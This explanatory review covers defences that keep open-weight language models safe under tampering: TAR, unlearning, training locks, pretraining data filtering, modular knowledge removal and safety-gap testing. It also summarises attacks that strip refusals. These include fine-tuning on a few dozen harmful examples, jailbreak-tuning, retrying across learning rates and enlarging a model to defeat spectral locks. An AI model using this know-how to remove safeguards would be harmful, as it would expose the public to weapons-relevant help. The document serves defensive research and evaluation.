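Here θ (theta) stands for the weights the developer releases, and an attack a changes them to a(θ). B is the attacker's budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps, and A(B) is the set of all attacks within that budget. H measures how much harmful help the altered model gives. U measures how well the released model does ordinary work, and the developer requires it to be at least u. Without this requirement, random weights would trivially solve the problem, because they resist tampering even though they do no useful work.

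Nobody can try every attack in A(B). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore replaced the worst attack with an average over a sample of attacks. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), looks for weights that minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

L_TR is high when the model still predicts dangerous text confidently after an attack, and L_retain is high when the released model has become worse at ordinary text. The two λs (lambdas) set how much each part counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 for L_TR and 1 for L_retain.

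They started with a model that already had a simple safeguard, which scrambled its answers about dangerous biology. One round of TAR then works like this:

1. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, picks an attack from a prepared set and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It runs the attacked copy on texts about the dangerous subject and calculates L_TR. The result is low if the copy has little idea which word comes next.
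3. It calculates which change to the weights would make the attacked copy even less certain. Tracing this back through all 64 steps would be very expensive, so TAR calculates the change for the attacked copy and applies it to the original model, as an approximation.
4. It repeats this for the other attacks in the sample and averages the changes.
5. It runs the original model on ordinary text and calculates a second change, which keeps the model's predictions accurate and its internal workings close to where they started.
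6. It adds the two changes together in the proportions set by the λs, adjusts the original model slightly and discards the attacked copies.

For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds. The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's error, but the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the simulated attacks eventually failed over all 64 steps.

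"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. It measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for weapons knowledge without containing it. Random guessing would score 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biology questions, and TAR reduced this to 28.1%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps, the average score was 35.2%. The same attacks raised the score of a model protected by RMU, an older safeguard, from 31.2% to 64.9%.

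TAR lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model whose refusals TAR had strengthened, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

The average of 35.2% can also hide attacks that worked. It would be the same if 20 attacks left the model at 28% and the other six brought it back to 59%, and an attacker needs only one of those six. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR held up unevenly against fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small number of weights, and against some learning rates that were not used in TAR's training.

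### Other ways to protect the weights

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model. RMU, a common unlearning method, changes the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers its layers produce. It pushes the representations of dangerous texts towards random noise and is meant to leave those of other texts unchanged. The model then does little better than guessing on questions about the dangerous subject.

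Tse and colleagues report that researchers have recovered knowledge that leading unlearning methods were meant to remove, by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. So few unrelated examples couldn't have retaught a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Many researchers therefore now prefer to leave dangerous material out of the initial training data.

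Related defences disrupt the model's internal representations of harmful requests so that it can't produce a coherent answer. Representation rerouting pushes these representations in a direction unrelated to the original one. It defended well against jailbreak prompts but poorly against tampering. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on tampered models with this defence, a higher rate than with ordinary refusal training. RepNoise, which is designed to withstand fine-tuning, pushes harmful representations towards noise at every layer.

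A developer trains a self-destructing model so that fine-tuning it to bring back harmful answers should also damage its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but performs badly. Companies should still be able to fine-tune it normally on harmless data. This defense depends on the attacker fine-tuning the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who host a model may be able to get past its safeguards more cheaply by manipulating prompts or internal representations, without changing the weights.

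Another approach leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes all further training slow or unstable. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues call this a lock on training in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by 3. The developer replaces it with two parts, the first multiplying by 30,000 and the second by 0.0001. Together they still multiply by 3, so users notice no difference. If a fine-tuning step adds 0.001 to the 3 in the original model, the input is multiplied by 3.001. If it adds 0.001 to the 0.0001 in the altered model, the input is multiplied by 33.

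The lock works by exaggerating numbers in the model, which makes the model's error curve very sharply as the weights change. The largest safe fine-tuning step is roughly 1/L, where L measures that sharpness, so ordinary steps wreck the model. An attacker can take smaller steps, but if the developer has made L large enough, the safe steps are too small to have any effect.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The researchers scaled up parts of five layers by a factor of 10,000, and every attempt to restore the model's biology knowledge with a standard training method made the model collapse. A newer training method, Muon, sometimes avoided the collapse at that factor, but not at 100,000. Even much larger factors had almost no effect on the model's ordinary performance. But the scaling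 also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a hospital, for example, couldn't adapt the model to its own records.

The same work contains a proof that the lock can't stop a skilled attacker. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer stretches its input. An attacker who understands the method can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger. If M is 1,000,000, a model three times the size brings it down to 100. If the developer responds by making M a thousand times larger, the attacker needs a model 4.5 times the original size to get the same result. The attacker's costs rise much more slowly than the developer's exaggeration, and the extra size is affordable for anyone with decent hardware. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing later training, so Rosati and colleagues conclude that a secure defence would have to work in some other way. Sakamoto,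 Ablin and colleagues, in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, have since proposed another kind of lock.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

In 2024 Qi and colleagues re-tested two of the most promising defences, RepNoise and TAR. The RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no protection.

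TAR had a similar problem. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third restored the biology score only to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, each one raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score.

An attacker can do the same thing and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in three, the chance that it works at least once in five attempts is

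1 − (2/3)^5 ≈ 0.87.

A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is durable, particularly when another attempt costs almost nothing.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR resisted some attacks. The first few fine-tuning steps caused very large changes that damaged the model, much as in the earlier approach that TAR was supposed to improve on. A small change to the attack's training settings avoided this damage, and the attack then worked reliably. The original tests hadn't included that change.

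Researchers found some of the missing knowledge in TAR's first public version without tampering with it. The model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% when they asked the same questions in a normal chat format. TAR's developers independently released a second version that fixed this, but it often replied with gibberish to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, down from 74.4% for the original model. It also answered 32% of the harmful requests in a broader test, up from 22%, perhaps because the new training had worn away some of the original refusals.

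Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that the version of TAR that Qi and colleagues examined could resist 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In their revised paper, which cites the re-tests, they claim hundreds. Casper and colleagues found the same gap across the field, with developers of defences often reporting resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples and outside testers confirming several hundred steps at most.

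Training speed explains part of the gap. Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, later helped show how badly it and other defences did when testers varied the speed. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B at five speeds and counted the steps, up to 510, that each model took to score 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The unprotected model started at 48%, so it also needed some training to reach 60%.

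| Protection | Slowest speed | Second-slowest speed | Fastest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 steps | 33 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU (unlearning) | Not within 510 steps | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 steps | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | Not within 510 steps | 126 steps | 66 steps |

TAR survived 500 steps of fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, but testing only at that rate would be misleading because an attacker would try a higher one.

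Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from safe makers. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows what the safe was tested against, but has no guarantee that it can never be opened. A comparable claim for a model would specify the kinds of tampering, the number of steps and the number of attempts. *TamperTest* would add detail to such a rating, because it measures the model throughout fine-tuning and can show when a safeguard starts to fail.

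### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues presented in August 2026, is a much broader test. It covers 21 open-weight models, five of which have extra protection. Of its nine kinds of tampering, two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it maliciously, and one manipulates its internal representations while it runs.

The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. They kept the most harmful result among the settings where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning.

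That condition makes the results more realistic. Without it, one attack made Qwen3-8B very compliant but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, so its advice probably wouldn't be very useful.

Even with the condition, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective kind was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreak prompts. It averaged 0.84 and was the worst attack for 14 of the 21 models. Simpler fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only a small add-on. The other three malicious kinds averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Manipulating the internal representations had a milder effect on the 7- and 8-billion-weight models.

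An attacker doesn't need the best method, because an ordinary one does almost as well. Choosing a different model doesn't protect much against tampering. Among the Qwen3 models, the versions with chat and safety training were slightly harder to tamper with than those without, but among the Llama 3 models they were easier. In a smaller set of tests, larger models weren't safer. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights.

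The extra protections helped little. TAR gave the clearest improvement, lowering the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from failing to follow the required answer format.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. With four of the seven, including a self-destructing design called SDD, the average score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others severely damaged the Llama models, reducing their MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and still allowed average harm scores of at least 0.70.

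The most encouraging result was against a much weaker attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. Hossain and colleagues adjusted a defence called Booster to withstand it, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The improvement was smaller on the base version of Llama-3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, models with the same defences scored at least 0.82.

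The weak attack resembles what a careless operator might do by accident. A company could easily collect 10,000 customer conversations without noticing that 200 contain abuse or dangerous advice. A defence that keeps the refusals intact in that case is worth having if it doesn't make the model noticeably worse. Even after the researchers had adjusted it, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 percentage points, which many developers would find too much.

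### What a few hundred steps cost

Several hundred training steps cost an attacker little. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts 10,000 steps on a model with 7 billion weights at about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, 300 steps cost $6. At the fastest speed in the table above, the attack took 56 more steps with TAR than with no protection, which would cost the attacker about another dollar.

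Larger models cost more per step. If the cost rises in proportion to size, a step on a model with 700 billion weights costs $2, and 300 steps cost $600. Nobody has published a good measurement of how the number of steps changes with size. It could rise, or it could fall because larger models learn from fewer examples. The attacker also needs suitable hardware, some engineering skill and usually a set of harmful examples. The examples may be easy to get, because Tse and colleagues report that attackers can get the model itself to produce them.

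The price of computing is falling too. The essay assumes that better hardware makes training 1.4 times cheaper each year, and that better methods could raise the total to 4.2 times. To keep the cost of removing a safeguard above $10,000 for three years, the cost today would have to be

10,000 × 1.4^3 ≈ $27,000

with better hardware alone, or

10,000 × 4.2^3 ≈ $740,000

with both. The known defences fall far short of either figure. There is also an upper limit to what any such defence can achieve, because an attacker won't pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train an equally capable model from scratch.

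### Does a small barrier still help?

Refusals that are easy to remove can still stop people who don't know how to remove them. Most people who might misuse a model have never fine-tuned one, and some would give up if their first attempt produced gibberish. One could therefore argue that even refusals that withstand only a few hundred fine-tuning steps prevent a good deal of harm.

Not everyone has to remove the safeguard themselves, which weakens this argument. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. An open release reaches all four groups at once, and ordinary users can download a version that a professional team has published with the safeguard removed.

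Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model and 100 of them are able to remove its safeguards. If those 100 keep their versions to themselves, the barrier stops the other 9,900. Now suppose that each of the 100 has a 3% chance of publishing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody publishes is

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05,

so on average the barrier stops only about 470 people. This assumes that everybody finds the published copy and trusts it. In practice some won't, and a hosting site may take it down. A copy may also be worse than the original or come with malicious software. But thousands of altered models are already easy to find, and people who publish them have an interest in making them work well.

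A safeguard on an open-weight model is useful to the extent that it delays the first good public copy with the safeguard removed. A typical user's lack of skill matters mainly until that copy appears. If a professional team needed six months to remove a safeguard, everyone would be protected for roughly that long, and defenders would have time to prepare. With current methods, removal may take an afternoon, including some failed attempts.

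AI is also lowering the skill barrier. The essay on moving targets notes that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering that tampering requires. A person who couldn't fine-tune a model alone may be able to with an agent's help, and the agent could itself run on a model with its refusals removed. The main remaining obstacle is the cost of computing, which is very low for now.

The argument for a small barrier is stronger when the weights aren't public. If a developer delivers a closed model to a bank's own network, nobody can offer the bank a ready-made version without refusals unless the weights have leaked. The bank's staff would have to do the tampering themselves, break their contract and justify it to their managers. A few hundred difficult steps might well put them off. But a defence ministry that considered the refusals a threat to its operations could hire people to remove them.

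## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of training work better?

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data instead of training the model to withhold it. An attacker can still make the model willing to answer, but it will know little about the subject until someone teaches it, which requires suitable texts as well as computing power.

In some tests, an attacker needed at least ten times as much fine-tuning to undo this filtering as to undo unlearning or other defences added after training. In others, the gap was much smaller. Either way, an attacker who already has the relevant texts needs little money for the computing.

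### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without the biology most relevant to weapons. A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, and running a good classifier over all of them is expensive. The researchers therefore designed a cheap first screen:

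1. A language model goes through 24,453 documents about the dangerous subject and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple word search checks every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training set, and about 92% pass at this point.
3. The rest go to a small classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. It estimates how likely each document is to contain dangerous biology.
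4. The developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold and keeps the others.

The classifier used about 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics chips.

O'Brien and colleagues tried two strengths of filter. The strong one skips the classifier and deletes everything the word search flags, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weak one does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in a short final phase with higher-quality text. Both are deliberately crude because the researchers preferred losing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the filter's recall at 98% and its precision at 44%, which means it removes 98 of every 100 dangerous documents, along with about 125 harmless ones.

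### What fine-tuning could restore

The models had 6.9 billion weights, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP's biology questions, the same stand-in for weapons knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a version that shows the model each answer separately and compares the probability the model assigns to each.

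On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking, a form of the representation rerouting described earlier. The researchers found no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Filtering therefore works well when operators are careless, because they can't accidentally bring back knowledge the model never had.

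The figure of 10,000 steps warrants some caution. All the reported attacks used the same learning rate, and testing only one can be misleading, as it was with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks, but they think it likely that other attacks would work better.

The computing is also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these long fine-tuning runs costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

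This assumes the attacker already has the texts. The WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise. The expense and expertise would stop many people who could afford the computing, but only until somebody publishes the texts or a retrained model.

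### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts given to it in a prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude write a question about each, meant to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

An operator can supply such passages automatically by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could read the papers without the model's help, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring if a model can combine twenty papers and explain why an experiment failed. O'Brien, the lead author, has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and that even aggressive filtering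 won't hold up as the models become more capable. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts how the model handles dangerous biology even when the text is in the prompt. Models with this defence largely failed the questions when given the abstract. Filtering, in turn, helps against fine-tuning, which easily undoes circuit breaking, because the filtered model still lacks the knowledge. The two defences together also did better than either alone against prompts containing 16 worked examples and against manipulation of the model's internal representations.

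However, none of the defences in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant papers. The fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the papers supply the information that the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering alone by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors in them and mixed the results into the training data. This made the model slightly slower to learn the real subject, but it often raised the filtered model's test scores. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

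### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with much less apparent effect. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way, after training both to stop refusing. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

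Thoroughness is probably the best explanation. If a training set contains 10,000 useful documents on a subject, a filter that removes half of them leaves 5,000, while one with 98% recall leaves 200. Even a few missed documents can matter. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The filter's effect shrank quickly once it missed a small share of the Spanish stories.

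The choice of tests may also have hidden an effect. Some of OpenAI's questions required finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which depends heavily on ordinary biology and careful reasoning, and a filter aimed at weapons wouldn't remove much of either. Also, o4-mini is a separate model rather than an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so other differences between the two could have hidden a modest loss.

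Wallace and colleagues found the result potentially reassuring, because if the missing biology made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

Researchers at Anthropic did train matching pairs of models, and they found a moderate effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a model's score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss elsewhere. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

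(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The details of the filter mattered a great deal, and a developer that tested only its classifier would have chosen the worse filter. The researchers' second, much larger classifier did best on artificial documents. But when they used it to double-check the first classifier's choices on real training data, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one.

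Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is probably sensitive to such details, and that developers publish too little for anyone to compare their methods. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that report filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the leading developers had precisely described what it removed, how much, and how it checked the result.

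### Does filtering work better in larger models?

gpt-oss is about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so scale is another possible explanation. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which should make every missed document more harmful. Experiments in 2026 suggest that filtering nevertheless gets more effective with size, at least among fairly small models.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They hid only the medical tokens in each document, so they didn't have to keep or delete an entire news article because of one paragraph about a disease. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. When they filtered whole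 documents, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 as much. Both effects grew with model size.

They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it has barely seen. After refusal training, the model with hidden medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

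The results on tampering are less comforting. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the model trained with hidden tokens as one protected by RMU, the unlearning method. With document filtering, the method closest to that of *Deep Ignorance*, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as with RMU.

The difference probably comes largely from how each paper defines a successful attack. Rathi and Radford's attacker only had to make the model as good at predicting medical papers as a small unfiltered model, which may take little more than learning their usual vocabulary and style. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attacker had to restore specific facts.

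*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) kept the document filter and added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. With a model of about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring its predictions up to the unfiltered model's level, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. Suppression raised the model's errors on general text only slightly, but the model did worse on biology questions.

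Although the twentyfold improvement is impressive, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text the model originally trained on. On medical questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one for longer, even after the attacker had trained it on about eight times that amount of medical text.

### Viruses in protein models

Developers of some models that learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary language already filter training data as a safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins.

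Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of filter with protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured, among other things, how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The larger models did worse on viral proteins, but their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

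Here the attacker can easily find training data, because most of the relevant sequences are public. But larger models took more resources to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They also found that the models didn't learn much about one family of viruses from sequences of another. Restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could therefore make filtering more useful, if copies aren't already widely available.

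An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests in which researchers trained a simple predictor on Evo 2's internal activations without changing the model's weights. The predictor estimated the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

### Why toxicity and hacking are harder to filter

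Filtering training data works for scientific knowledge but much less well for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because helping someone grow a dangerous virus requires particular facts, which appear in a small share of training documents, while insulting someone takes only ordinary words. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one such family of models, filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

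Defenders need most of the knowledge that hacking requires. *CyberDualEval* (2026) shows this overlap by dividing each of 430 security tasks into three stages. In one example, the programming language PHP mishandles an error while reading a compressed file and can write data outside the memory set aside for it. In the first stage, the model explains the flaw. In the second, it produces a file that makes PHP crash, which proves that the flaw is real. In the third, it turns the crash into a working attack, such as one that runs the attacker's code. A maintainer needs the explanation to fix the flaw and often wants the crash to check the repair. A filter that removed everything useful for the third stage would also remove much of the knowledge needed for the first two.

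*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which marks dangerous passages during training instead of deleting them, found the same overlap. For biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. For cybersecurity, the researchers also had to add harmless security documents, because the model otherwise tended to refuse harmless questions about security.

Some researchers don't want to remove hacking skills from AI models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders will need AI agents with offensive skills. It suggests access controls so that only authorised people can use these agents, which rules out a public download.

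Filtering documents also doesn't stop a model from learning skills through practice, as GLM-5.3 did when Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities. To build a good programming model without hacking skills, a developer would have to restrict that practice too, and the model would probably lose much of its ability to find and fix bugs.

### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed gap in its knowledge. A developer that wants to give virologists a complete version has to train a second model, which is very expensive at the largest sizes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to get both from one training run. The method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own group of extra neurons in every layer. When the model trains on virology, only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete or keep each group,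 so one run with four subjects gives 16 possible versions.

A developer could publish the weights without the sensitive groups and offer the complete model to vetted users on its own servers. An attacker who downloaded the public version would have to teach it the missing subjects. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by fine-tuning. The difference between the versions with and without the group grew with model size.

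One of the four subjects was cybersecurity, so at least some of that knowledge can be separated. But the tests measured how well the models predicted text about each subject, not whether they could find or exploit a real flaw. Anthropic warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. It hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

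## How can a developer measure what a model will do without its safeguards?

A developer who filters a model's training data or trains it to refuse may still not know how much harmful help an attacker could get from the published weights. The most direct way to find out is to remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and test the model.

Many developers test only the version they plan to publish. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in Meta's, Alibaba's or DeepSeek's disclosures about their open-weight models that any of them had tested a version with the refusals removed. Testing only the published version can mislead, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to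 do better at biology, it scored higher than the 20% that human experts achieved.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues call a model's ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is

capability with safeguards removed − capability with safeguards intact.

To measure this capability directly, researchers would need a set of truly dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be risky to publish. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, their free software for running such tests, estimates it from two safer measurements:

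effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of WMDP's multiple-choice questions that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, correctly or not. The toolkit has 283 such requests for biology.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a small model and a large one, with these results:

| | Small model | Large model |
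|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Compliance as shipped | 4% | 4% |
| Compliance with safeguards removed | 95% | 95% |
| Capability as shipped | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Capability with safeguards removed | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With the safeguards removed, the large model is much more dangerous than the small one. A developer that tested only the shipped versions would miss this, because those versions look almost equally safe.

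The numbers in the table are close to what Dombrowski and colleagues found for five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests as shipped, and with up to 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards. One way of removing them was to fine-tune the model on just 51 harmful examples. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. The gap between models with and without safeguards also grew with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

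Fine-tuning typically made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the drop was smaller for larger models. A second method, which edits the weights without training, left the quality of the answers almost unchanged.

The estimate is rough. A model that only guessed on WMDP but complied with every request would still score 0.25. After a correction for lucky guesses, the small model in the example has an accuracy of 40% and the large one 80%, so the gap doubles between them instead of growing by about half. The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as WMDP's harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the estimate is too high if the model does worse on the dangerous questions.

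A model can have a small safety gap and still be dangerous. The gap may be small because the model was trained on well-filtered data and has little dangerous knowledge to uncover, but a model that never refuses also has no gap, because its safeguards weren't blocking anything. A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore look mainly at its score with safeguards removed. The gap shows how much ordinary tests would understate that score.

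### OpenAI's study before releasing gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out what a skilled and well-funded attacker could turn gpt-oss into. They assumed this attacker could collect specialised training data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and then to become as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

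Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on specialist material and taught it to make better use of a web browser. They then compared it with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that had no refusals. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The altered model was good at written questions but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training for that skill. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

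They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close to the original gpt-oss. In the SecureBio tests, it beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points.

The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. The trained model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Refusals weren't the obstacle, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these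 tasks.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High a month earlier, which suggests that the margin in biology wasn't large.

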